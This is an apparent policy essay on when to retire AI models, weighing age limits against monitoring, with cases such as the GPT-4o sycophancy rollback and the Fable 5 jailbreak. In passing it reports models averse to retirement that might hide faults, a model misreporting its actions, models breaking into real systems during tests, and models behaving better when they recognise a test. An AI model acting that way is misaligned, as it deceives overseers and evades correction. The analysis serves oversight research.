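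Those scenarios left the model no acceptable way to object, so they are weak evidence of how often a real retirement would cause trouble. They are still relevant to the choice between retiring models by age and by condition. A model that acts to avoid replacement would have a reason to hide faults that would trigger its retirement. If the date were fixed in advance, hiding them would gain it nothing, though it might try to avoid retirement in other ways.

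In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Fiora Starlight (2026) describes older Claude models as strongly averse to their own retirement and newer ones as much less so. The essay was written for the research group Anima Labs, which did not review it. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic in ways that damage them. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic trained them to be less averse. The company says it responds to shutdown-avoiding behaviour partly by training models to view such situations more positively. We can't tell from what a model writes about its retirement whether this training changed its attitude or only the way it talks about the subject.

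Anthropic promises to keep the weights of its public models and of models it uses heavily inside the company. When it deprecates a model, it also interviews the model about its development and use and records the answers in a report, but it does not promise to act on them. In a trial run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement and asked for a standard interview process and more support for users who valued a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a support page.

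Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat app, and to others through the API on request. In its interview, the model expressed interest in sharing its reflections, so Anthropic set up a newsletter for its weekly essays, which staff review but don't edit before posting. Anthropic admits that such interviews are imperfect because the answers depend on context and on how much the model trusts the company.

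Researchers and devoted users lose much less when a model is retired if they can still get access on request, but Anthropic has not committed to offering this for other models. Keeping the weights costs much less than providing access. It also has a benefit missing from Anthropic's lists: a provider can restore a model it withdrew on a false alarm, which makes it safer to act on a trigger before the evidence is complete.

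## When are models withdrawn because of what they did?

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT users to an update of GPT-4o that agreed with them too readily. It praised almost any idea, validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Four days later, OpenAI started moving everyone back to the previous version.

### An update that testers liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the tests before launch missed the problem. The update generally did well on automated tests of ability and behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, the technical name for this kind of flattery. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI relied on the test and trial results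 and launched it.

Part of the cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had limited flattery. People often reward agreement, so the new signal trained the model to win approval, which was also what the user trial measured. A withdrawal trigger based on user approval would probably not have fired, because approval could rise as the model got worse.

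OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25 and watched early use for two days. By Sunday, April 27, it had decided that the model was misbehaving. It edited the system prompt that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI lists user feedback as one of several signals it was watching, while VentureBeat (2025) attributes the rollback to widespread reports from users. Complaints probably mattered most, since the launch tests had not revealed the problem. The switch was quick because OpenAI could return to a model that had been serving the same users the week before.

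OpenAI promised afterwards to treat deception, hallucination, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. In September 2026, it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). This time the company acted before release, so no customer had to switch to another model.

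### A senator's complaint about Gemma

Gemma is a family of open-weight models that Google makes for developers. In autumn 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn found that Gemma had invented criminal allegations against her and links to news articles supporting them, according to her office's press release, *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025). She complained to Google, which then removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. The OECD's record of the incident, *Google Suspends Gemma AI After Defamation Incident Involving U.S. Senator* (2025), is dated October 31.

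Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim* (2025) reproduces Google's explanation that people who weren't developers had been asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, a use the company had never intended. Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) notes that developers could still reach the model through the API. Anyone who had downloaded the weights could also keep using them.

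Google therefore made the model harder for the public to reach but didn't repair it or end its service. That seems reasonable if the main problem was that the wrong people were relying on it. But language models had been inventing facts for years, so Google would already have known about the fault. The new development was a complaint from a senator, shortly after she questioned a Google representative about Gemma at a Senate hearing.

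### Three days of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and took it offline on June 12 because of a government order. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way around the model's safeguards that got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon reported this to the US government, which responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards.

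Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that a narrow jailbreak does not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. The company later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Independent cybersecurity experts also told the government that other leading models had the problem.

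An unnamed US official told Axios that Anthropic arrived in Washington hoping to show it had already resolved the issue, but that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency wanted further fixes (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days, with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8.

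Anthropic and the government disagree about when a jailbreak justifies taking a model offline. If the jailbreak must give attackers something they can't get elsewhere, the evidence favours Anthropic. If any bypass of a very capable model's safeguards is enough, the government was right to act. However, Anthropic suspects that no provider can make a model immune to jailbreaks, and if it is right, no company could keep such a model in service for long under the second standard.

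Anthropic has since started drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to use
- how easily people can find it

Anthropic says it would begin deploying countermeasures for the most severe class as soon as it had confirmed the severity. A scale like this could give companies' emergency clauses the numerical limit they lack, though Anthropic has not proposed a score at which a model must be withdrawn.

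### How far was the model to blame at Zillow?

Zillow, a US property website, began buying and reselling homes in April 2018 under the name Zillow Offers. An algorithm and human pricing analysts estimated what each home was worth, and models forecast how its value would change before Zillow could sell it. On November 2, 2021, the company announced it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices (Zillow Group, 2021).

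Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had bought them in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240–265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had contracted to buy but not yet bought, so stopping the programme did not stop the losses straight away.

Zillow's forecasts had to look up to six months ahead, or longer, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. Like the bank with its late fraud labels, Zillow could learn how good a forecast was only when the home sold, and by then it had bought many more. The market also slowed quickly. In May 2021, sales of homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000 were up 48% on the year before, but by early November growth had fallen to about 3%, according to Bank of America figures in Fortune (2021).

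Investors who sued Zillow gave a different explanation. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), an order from the federal court in Seattle, sets out their allegations. They alleged that the algorithm at first underestimated how fast prices were rising, so Zillow bought too few homes, and that Zillow then started "Project Ketchup", which added a markup to the prices recommended by the algorithm and the analysts. By their account, the markup averaged 4% to 8% between about June and August 2021.

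The alleged markup would be enough to explain much of the damage. Zillow aimed to keep its average result on each home within two percentage points of breaking even, and in the second quarter of 2021 it made about 5.8%. That is about $23,000 on a $400,000 home, while the markup would have cost Zillow $16,000 to $32,000. Even with perfect forecasts, Zillow could have lost money on many of these homes.

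The investors also allege that Zillow paid contractors so little for renovations that some refused the work, and that this left the company with unsold homes as the market slowed. In its filing to the US financial regulator, Zillow cites capacity constraints and labour problems as well as unpredictable prices (Zillow Group).

These are still allegations. The judge had to assume they were true when he let most of the case proceed, and the trial is set for September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*. Even so, the forecasts alone don't seem to explain the programme's failure. If the investors are right, a better model would not have saved it, because managers were overriding the model's prices.

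| What left service | Signal | Who raised it | Time from release | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Flattery | Users, and OpenAI's own monitoring | 4 days | The previous version |
| Gemma on AI Studio | False criminal allegations | A US senator | Unclear, because reports don't name the version | Nothing on AI Studio, but the API stayed open |
| Claude Fable 5 | Bypassed safeguards | Amazon's researchers | 3 days | Older Claude models, then Fable 5 with a new filter |
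| Zillow Offers | Losses on homes | Zillow | 3 years and 7 months | Nothing |

### What prompts withdrawal across forty cases

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns to stop the use of algorithms that critics considered harmful. The systems ranged from chatbots to tools for predicting crime and allocating welfare, and some used hand-written rules rather than machine learning. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems by the time of the study.

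Most campaigns against a system began when the public learned that it existed or that it was doing harm. Critics then gathered evidence, publicised it and argued with the owner, who eventually decided whether to repair the system, drop it or do nothing. Press coverage and large independent audits were especially effective. Oregon's child welfare agency had been using a risk-prediction tool for four years when the Associated Press published an investigation of it, and two weeks later the agency decided to stop using the tool.

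Withdrawal took anywhere from days to years. Meta withdrew the public demo of its science model Galactica within three days, and a South Korean start-up withdrew its chatbot Lee-Luda after 20 days. The US National Eating Disorders Association had run its chatbot Tessa for 15 months before an activist posted screenshots of it giving advice that could trigger an eating disorder. An executive accused her of lying, but the association announced two days later that it would shut Tessa down. In Arkansas, people whose home care had been cut by an algorithm needed three years and a court ruling to end its use.

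In most cases where a model was abandoned, the owner chose to abandon it. Courts and regulators took much longer, often several years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement over one algorithm.

The severity of the harm doesn't seem to explain these differences well. A cut in home care is surely worse than a foolish answer from a demo, yet the demo was withdrawn far sooner. Johnson and colleagues found that owners responded faster when criticism was highly visible and when the algorithm was a consumer product. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were also much easier to drop than systems that other processes relied on. When courts ruled against the algorithms that assessed people for care, officials had to train human assessors quickly, so a standby is useful for these systems too, even if it consists of people.

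Withdrawal often left the earlier damage in place, because most owners did not revisit decisions the system had already made. Some vendors also went on selling the same product elsewhere. The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, which predicted where crimes would occur, but dozens of other US cities still had contracts with its maker. Johnson and colleagues count a system as abandoned if even one organisation dropped it, so the figure of 24 overstates how many systems disappeared completely.

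Owners withdrew several models within three weeks of release, long before any plausible age limit. These withdrawals fit the pattern of early failures that Nowlan and Heap found in aircraft, although new models also get the most attention, so their faults are more likely to be noticed. Annual replacement might have ended Tessa or Zillow Offers sooner, but only if the owners had also reconsidered whether they needed the system at all.

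### Outside complaints and quiet withdrawals

In the published cases, outsiders usually report the problem. Amazon did so for Fable 5 and a senator did for Gemma, and users were at least part of the reason for the GPT-4o rollback. Only Zillow seems to have acted mainly on its own figures, and its losses were so large that investors would soon have noticed them.

But this record is badly skewed. Johnson and colleagues looked for campaigns against algorithms and chose cases with enough public material to reconstruct what happened. Like Bajaj's collection of failures, the record probably leaves out faults that an internal alarm caught early.

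Suppose, for example, that internal monitoring prompts 80 of every 100 withdrawals and outside complaints prompt the other 20. If the public hears about 5% of the first group and 90% of the second, the public record will contain four internal cases and 18 external ones. Outsiders will appear to have caught 82% of the faults when they caught only 20%. Published cases show that internal monitoring sometimes fails, even at companies with plenty of money and skilled staff, but we can't use them to estimate how often.

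Companies may also withdraw a model for a fault but give another reason in public. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it cited low usage. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder, OpenAI officials had also said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain and that they preferred to move users to safer models. Shortly before the retirement, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, had mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else.

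If the report is right, GPT-4o's retirement was partly condition-based, even though OpenAI presented it as routine. OpenAI retired the model 21 months after its first release, whereas the flattering update lasted four days. The update also had an obvious replacement that users already knew, while many of GPT-4o's most devoted users refused to accept a successor. Johnson and colleagues suspect that public explanations leave out other motives too, such as pressure from shareholders.

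### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit duty to withdraw a faulty system. The duty applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must monitor these systems throughout their lives. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system doesn't meet the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Under Article 26, an organisation using the system must suspend it if it has reason to think that normal use poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. These duties would not cover the fraud model in the bank example, because the Act exempts fraud detection from its high-risk category for credit.

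These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's Parliament and Council agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Under that agreement, the duties do not yet apply.

For general-purpose models, the EU has a voluntary code of practice that most large AI companies have signed. Its safety chapter, which covers the most powerful models, bases reviews on both time and condition. Signatories review their safety framework at least every 12 months and, with some exceptions, update their report on each of their most capable models at least every six months. They must do either sooner if they have good reason to think their earlier safety case no longer holds. If the risk becomes unacceptable, the options include restricting, withdrawing or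 recalling the model. Since August 2026, the AI Act has also let the European Commission ask for a recall.

In 2011, US bank regulators issued guidance telling banks to review each model at least once a year, and to monitor whether changes in customers or markets called for adjusting, redeveloping or replacing it. In April 2026, they replaced this with guidance that lets banks decide how often to review models according to risk, and that excludes generative AI. NIST's voluntary framework also lets organisations choose how often to review their systems. It recommends being ready to deactivate a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use, but sets no numerical limit.

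| Rule | Runs on time | Runs on condition |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Reports of serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Correction, withdrawal, disabling or recall |
| EU code of practice | Framework review every 12 months; model reports every 6 months for the most capable models | Earlier reviews; restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| US bank guidance, 2011–2026 | Review at least once a year | Adjustment, redevelopment or replacement |
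| US bank guidance since April 2026 | Review at intervals the bank chooses | Action when monitoring finds a problem |
| NIST framework (voluntary) | Review at intervals the organisation chooses | Deactivation |

None of these rules sets a maximum age for a model. They require regular reviews, and whether a model must be withdrawn depends on its condition. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank could have kept the same fraud model for ten years, as long as the model passed a review every year.

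## How much risk of a missed fault justifies an age limit?

A faulty model can pass a review every year if the reviews miss the fault. An age limit would eventually remove it, along with many sound models. Two decisions in aviation show how much the choice between age limits and inspections depends on what inspectors can find. In the 1980s, the US Air Force stopped retiring some engine parts at a fixed age and began inspecting them instead. But in 2010, the US aviation regulator set a limit for airliners because inspectors could not reliably find one kind of damage.

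### Engine disks and retirement for cause

The disks that hold a jet engine's blades develop cracks after many flights, and a disk that breaks can destroy the engine. The Air Force used to retire every disk at the age when engineers expected 1 in 1,000 to have a crack about 0.03 inches (0.8 mm) long. Harris (1987) points out in *Engine Component Retirement for Cause* that this meant discarding 999 good disks to remove one bad one.

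The limit came so early because nobody could predict when a particular disk would crack. In the metals used in the F100, the engine of the F-15 and F-16 fighters, some samples lasted at least ten times as long as others before a crack started. Once a crack exists, its growth varies only by a factor of about two. Retirement for cause relies on this more predictable growth. Mechanics inspect each disk at a scheduled overhaul, put it back in service if they find no crack, and retire it if they do.

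The method doesn't require anyone to know when a crack will start, but inspectors must find it before it breaks the disk. Everything therefore depends on the probability of detection, which is the chance that an inspection finds a crack of a given size. Inspectors rarely find the smallest cracks and seldom miss large ones. To be safe, engineers assume that every disk leaves the workshop with a crack just small enough for the inspectors to have missed. They calculate how long that crack would take to break the disk, and divide the answer by a safety factor:

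time until next inspection = time for the missed crack to break the disk / safety factor

Suppose the largest crack inspectors could miss would need 8,000 engine cycles to break the disk, and the safety factor is two. The disk then flies 4,000 cycles before its next inspection, when the crack will be larger and easier to find. With better equipment, the largest crack inspectors could miss is smaller and takes longer to break the disk, so the disk can fly longer between inspections.

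The Air Force introduced the method for 28 parts of the F100 engine. Harris projected savings of $966 million from 1986 to 2006, plus a share of another $656 million, for a total of over $1.2 billion. These forecasts come from Pratt & Whitney, which makes the engine and developed the method, so they may be too high.

Age still mattered under the new system. The Air Force planned to retire the F100 engine's high-pressure turbine units at a certain overhaul without inspecting them, because they were likely to have cracks by then. Its maintenance plan also did not provide for flying any F100 beyond 12,000 cycles, or about 25 years.

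The 999 good disks were probably not all free of cracks. *Cost/Risk Analysis for Disk Retirement* (Allison, Besuner and colleagues, 1984) reports that microscope examination of 49 retired disks from a different engine found surface cracks in 45. Some of these cracks were much shorter than 0.03 inches, so many of the disks may have been safe to fly for years, but the savings came from managing small cracks rather than from proving that the disks had none.

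More than twenty years after Harris's report, the Air Force was still retiring some engine parts by age. Meltzer (2009), in *AFRL program saves nearly $300M in turbine engine repair*, quotes an Air Force engineer who complained that this approach discarded 1,000 parts to remove one. The parts were retired at 8,000 cycles, although almost all could have lasted another 4,000, or about seven and a half years. Inspectors often had to find smaller flaws before the parts could safely stay in service that long, and doing so with their existing equipment would have taken too long to keep enough aircraft ready.

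### Cracks that join up

Each flight stretches the metal around the rows of rivets in an airliner's body as the cabin pressure rises and falls. After enough flights, small cracks can form at many rivets at once. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, calls this widespread fatigue damage. Each crack may be too small to find, but neighbouring cracks can join and grow so fast that the structure fails before the next inspection. The calculation for engine disks does not work here because the warning time is shorter than any practical gap between inspections.

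In April 1988, an 18-foot section of the upper body tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant died and eight passengers were injured. Over the next two decades, the FAA issued about 100 safety orders for this kind of damage, a quarter of them too urgent to wait for public comment. Most required inspections, and the FAA later had to replace the majority with wider inspections or structural changes. According to the FAA's *Aging Airplane Program* (2010), people often found the cracks by luck, for example while stripping paint.

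The 2010 rule requires manufacturers to set a "limit of validity" for each type of large airliner. This is the number of flights or flying hours up to which tests and analysis show that widespread damage won't occur. No airline may fly the aircraft beyond this limit, though it might not become dangerous until well after that.

The FAA's *Establishing and Implementing Limit of Validity to Prevent Widespread Fatigue Damage* (2011) describes how a manufacturer sets the limit:

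1. Choose a provisional limit, based on the age of the fleet and earlier tests.
2. List the parts of the structure where many small cracks could form.
3. For each part, show that the damage won't occur before the limit. If the existing evidence can't show this, estimate when half the fleet would have the damage if nobody intervened, and plan any inspections, modifications or replacements needed to prevent it.
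4. Raise or lower the limit in light of the results, and submit it to the FAA for approval.

Anyone may apply to extend a limit, but they must provide the same kind of proof as for the original limit. This will probably include new fatigue tests on a full-size airframe, for which the FAA suggests allowing about four years. While tests on a new design are still running, airlines may fly each aircraft for at most half as many flights as the test airframe has completed.

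Several airlines and trade groups opposed the rule. They argued that no catastrophic accident since Aloha was directly due to widespread damage and that existing inspections were enough. Others said that a single age limit would not account for how differently airlines use their aircraft, and that owners would neglect maintenance as the limit approached. The FAA's best reply was that existing inspections could not reliably find these cracks. Its answer on neglect was weaker, since it relied mostly on airlines' record of retiring aircraft and generally maintaining them safely until retirement.

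The FAA also expected the limit to force only one aircraft to retire in 20 years, at a present-value cost of $3.6 million, and to save $4.8 million by avoiding emergency orders. The expected cost was low partly because some manufacturers planned to set their limits 33% to 180% above the aircraft's original design goal.

### How often can a monitor miss?

An extension of the earlier Weibull example can explain both decisions. In that example, the failure rate rises with age (shape 2, scale 24 months) and a planned replacement costs 1 unit. The figures are again only illustrative.

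Assume that monitoring is free, never gives a false alarm, and detects a fault just before it causes a failure, except when it misses the fault entirely. If the miss rate is m, the average cost of a fault is

K = Cp + m·(Cf − Cp)

with Cp and Cf again the costs of a planned replacement and a failure. If a failure costs 50 units and monitoring misses 10% of faults, K is 1 + 0.1 × 49, or 5.9 units. Models in this example last 21.3 months on average if nobody retires them early, so monitoring alone costs 5.9/21.3, or 0.28 units a month. The best age limit without monitoring is about 3.4 months and costs 0.58.

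The table shows how low the miss rate must be for monitoring alone to beat the best age limit alone.

| Cost of a failure | Monthly cost of the best age limit | Monitoring is cheaper if its miss rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 66% |
| 50 | 0.58 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 2.63 | 5.5% |

For the bank, where a failure costs 5 units, even a poor monitor is better than an age limit. When a failure is very expensive, the monitor has to be much better to outperform an age limit.

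The bank can also use both. It can then find the best age limit with the formula for planned replacement, using K in place of the cost of a failure. The next table shows the results for a failure cost of 50.

| Miss rate | Monthly cost, monitoring alone | Monthly cost, monitoring and age limit | Best age limit (months) | Saving from adding the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.20 | 0.41 | 4.9 | 65% |
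| 25% | 0.62 | 0.29 | 6.9 | 53% |
| 10% | 0.28 | 0.19 | 11 | 32% |
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.14 | 16 | 17% |
| 2% | 0.093 | 0.090 | 26 | 3% |
| 1% | 0.070 | 0.070 | 41 | 0.2% |

With a 10% miss rate, adding an 11-month limit reduces missed failures from about one every 18 years to one every 45. With a 1% miss rate, the best limit is so late that few models would reach it, and the bank could omit the limit.

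In this example, an age limit saves at least 10% when the miss rate multiplied by the extra cost of a failure (Cf − Cp) is more than about 1.7 units. A limit therefore becomes worth adding at a miss rate of about 43% if a failure costs 5 units, 3.5% if it costs 50, and 0.17% if it costs 1,000. The bank doesn't need an age limit if its monitor misses 10% of faults that cost 5 units each.

Real monitoring costs money and gives false alarms. If a failure costs 50 units and monitoring misses 10% of faults, monitoring alone is cheaper than an age limit alone as long as the monitoring and its false alarms together cost less than 0.31 units a month. If a unit is $20,000, that is about $6,100.

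As with any planned replacement, these savings disappear if the failure rate is constant. With an average life of 24 months and a 10% miss rate, monitoring alone would then cost 5.9/24, or 0.25 units a month. Adding an 11-month limit would raise this to 0.32 without preventing any missed failures, and no miss rate would justify the limit.

The FAA could justify a limit because it knew that widespread damage becomes more likely with age and is certain if an aircraft flies for long enough without intervention. It also knew that inspectors usually couldn't find the damage in time. A high miss rate alone would not have been enough.

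### What a clean record can prove

To use these thresholds, the bank needs to know its monitor's miss rate. It could find out by planting faults, for example by secretly running damaged copies of its model on old payments and counting how many of the copies the monitor catches.

Suppose the monitor catches all 30 planted faults. The bank could then be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 10% of faults like these. Under the rule of three, if something has not happened in n independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of n trials without a single case is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a higher rate would make a clean record unlikely.

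The table shows how many planted faults a monitor would have to catch, without missing any, to meet each of the thresholds above with 95% confidence. It uses the exact formula because the shortcut is inaccurate for small numbers.

| Cost of a failure | To show that monitoring alone beats an age limit alone | To show that adding a limit would save less than 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 50 | 12 | 85 |
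| 1,000 | 53 | about 1,760 |

A bank could easily plant six faults, and a large company could manage 85. Planting 1,760 different and realistic faults would be very hard. If a failure would be a disaster and the failure rate rises with age, nobody is likely to prove that monitoring is good enough to make an age limit unnecessary.

Planted faults also tend to be the kind that somebody has already thought of, so a monitor could catch all 85 and still miss a new kind of fault every time. A crack that engine inspectors miss keeps growing and is easier to find next time, but a fault in a model's weights doesn't grow, so a monthly test that missed it in January will probably miss it in June.

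The rule of three also applies to tests of the model itself. If a model does nothing harmful in 1,000 test conversations, its true rate of harm is probably below 0.3%. A service that handles ten million conversations a day could still have up to 30,000 harmful ones a day at that rate. The rule holds only if the tests resemble real use, and for AI models that assumption is often the weakest part of the argument.

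### How often do AI developers miss faults?

No one has published a figure for how often faults in deployed AI models are missed. The best evidence comes from a few incidents that developers have investigated in detail.

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told to attack a simulated target and that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of test runs and found three incidents. It missed the fourth, from January, because it had overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across those runs in August while gathering records for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models.

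Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. That is reassuring, but by then Anthropic knew what it was looking for. Even if the four had been a fair test of the search, finding all four would be compatible with a miss rate as high as 53%.

Anthropic also checked whether its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The test runs had left out the safeguards that protect its public products.

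| Safeguard | Result on the three incidents |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions as they happen | Caught them reliably |
| Filters for cyberattacks used with Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Filters for dangerous actions in Claude Code's automatic mode | Would have blocked two |
| New monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards | Would have missed one |

The observed miss rate is 33% (one miss in three), but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to 91%, a range that includes every threshold in the first table of miss rates. The results support using several safeguards, since each incident would have been caught by at least one of them.

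Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning that the models could behave this badly. More of the same tests would probably not have helped, because the company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted area. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, in separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. At that rate, 20 similar runs would have a 99% chance of showing the behaviour at least once, so the kind of test mattered much more than the number.

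Outside reviewers are cautious too. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

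A company can also set a limit for its models and fail to notice in time that one has crossed it. This may have happened at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold for their ability to automate AI research.

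### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so applying the rule of three to a clean test record could give too low an upper limit on its rate of harm. Suppose a model recognises 80% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 200 of 1,000 clean tests are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the upper limit rises from 0.3% to 1.5%. If it recognises every test, the record provides no upper limit.

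Developers don't know the true share. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

It is hard to tell whether newer models are safer, because models may behave differently when they think a situation is simulated. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated. They might have behaved better if they had thought it was real, so 30% may be too high as an estimate for real use. It could also be too low if a model sometimes behaved well because it suspected a test.

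According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. Replacing Mythos 5 removes much of the fault if training made the difference, but if awareness did, the successor may have the same fault and be better at passing the test for it.

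### Faults that an age limit can't fix

A high miss rate doesn't necessarily justify an age limit, because a model may already have faults when it enters service. The models in Anthropic's four incidents were all in tests that the company runs before release, so an age limit of even a month would have come too late.

Replacing a model doesn't reduce the risk of a hidden fault if the new model is just as likely to have one. Suppose one new model in ten has a serious fault that monitoring never finds. The bank will then spend about a tenth of its time using a faulty model, whether it keeps each model for six months or three years. With a shorter limit, the periods with a faulty model are shorter but more frequent.

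Shorter periods of use help if a fault does more harm the longer it goes unnoticed. For example, a flaw may do no damage until criminals discover it, which might take them a year. The failure rate then starts low and rises, as in the Weibull example, and retiring the model after ten months could prevent most of the losses. But if the same trick works on the next model, the bank gains little.

Faults often carry over from one model to the next. The four incidents involved four different models, including versions of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic had already described milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier models. Mythos 5.1's lower rate of harm in the simulation is a good reason to prefer it to Mythos 5, but that reason applied from the day Mythos 5.1 became available, regardless of Mythos 5's age.

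A successor can be more dangerous than the model it replaces. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right that the risk was low mainly because the models had limited abilities, replacing an old model with a more capable one removes some of that protection. A company that follows its safety policy by retiring a weak model on schedule could therefore increase the risk of a catastrophe if it moves users to a stronger one.

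An age limit is therefore most useful against faults that become more likely with time, escape monitoring and don't carry over to the next model. Few of the known problems with AI models clearly meet all three conditions. A model's knowledge becomes steadily more outdated, and a newer model's is usually more current, but this is one of the easiest faults to detect because the owner can ask about recent facts. No study has shown that hidden misbehaviour becomes more likely as a model ages. Attackers' knowledge of a particular model may come closest to meeting all three conditions, since they have good reason to keep it secret, but the evidence that it grows with the model's age is weak.

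### Combining a floor, triggers and an age limit

An organisation can rely mainly on monitoring and set an age limit in case monitoring misses a fault. The table shows, with example numbers, how a bank that rents its fraud model might do this.

| Part | Rule | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | The supplier keeps the model available for at least 12 months, unless it has a serious fault | Gives the bank time to recover the cost of switching |
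| Triggers | The bank reviews the model if more than 4% of sampled decisions are wrong two weeks in a row, or after any serious incident | Catch the faults that the bank can see |
| Age limit | The model leaves service 24 months after its training data end | Limits how long an unseen fault can last |
| Extension | Up to six more months at a time, but only on new evidence | Keeps a sound model in use |

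The floor restricts the supplier but not the bank. Anthropic already sets floors of this kind with its earliest retirement dates, but it doesn't combine them with published triggers or an age limit.

The triggers should apply until the model is retired. Otherwise the owner might tolerate a fault because the model's retirement is near, as critics of the FAA rule feared would happen with old aircraft. If the failure rate rises with age, the bank has reason to respond to weaker alarms as the limit approaches, as in the KLM study.

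The extension rule is the most important part to borrow from the FAA. An aircraft that reaches its limit must stop flying unless somebody has already proved that it can safely continue. This protects against missed faults because a lack of alarms is not enough to keep the aircraft in service.

For an AI model, repeating the tests from its launch would not count as new evidence, because a model with fixed weights would probably pass them again. A request for an extension should include at least:

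- results on recent cases whose right answers the owner has checked
- tests against the attacks that are public at the time
- a count of how many newly planted faults the monitor caught and missed
- the record of similar models at the age the owner wants this one to reach

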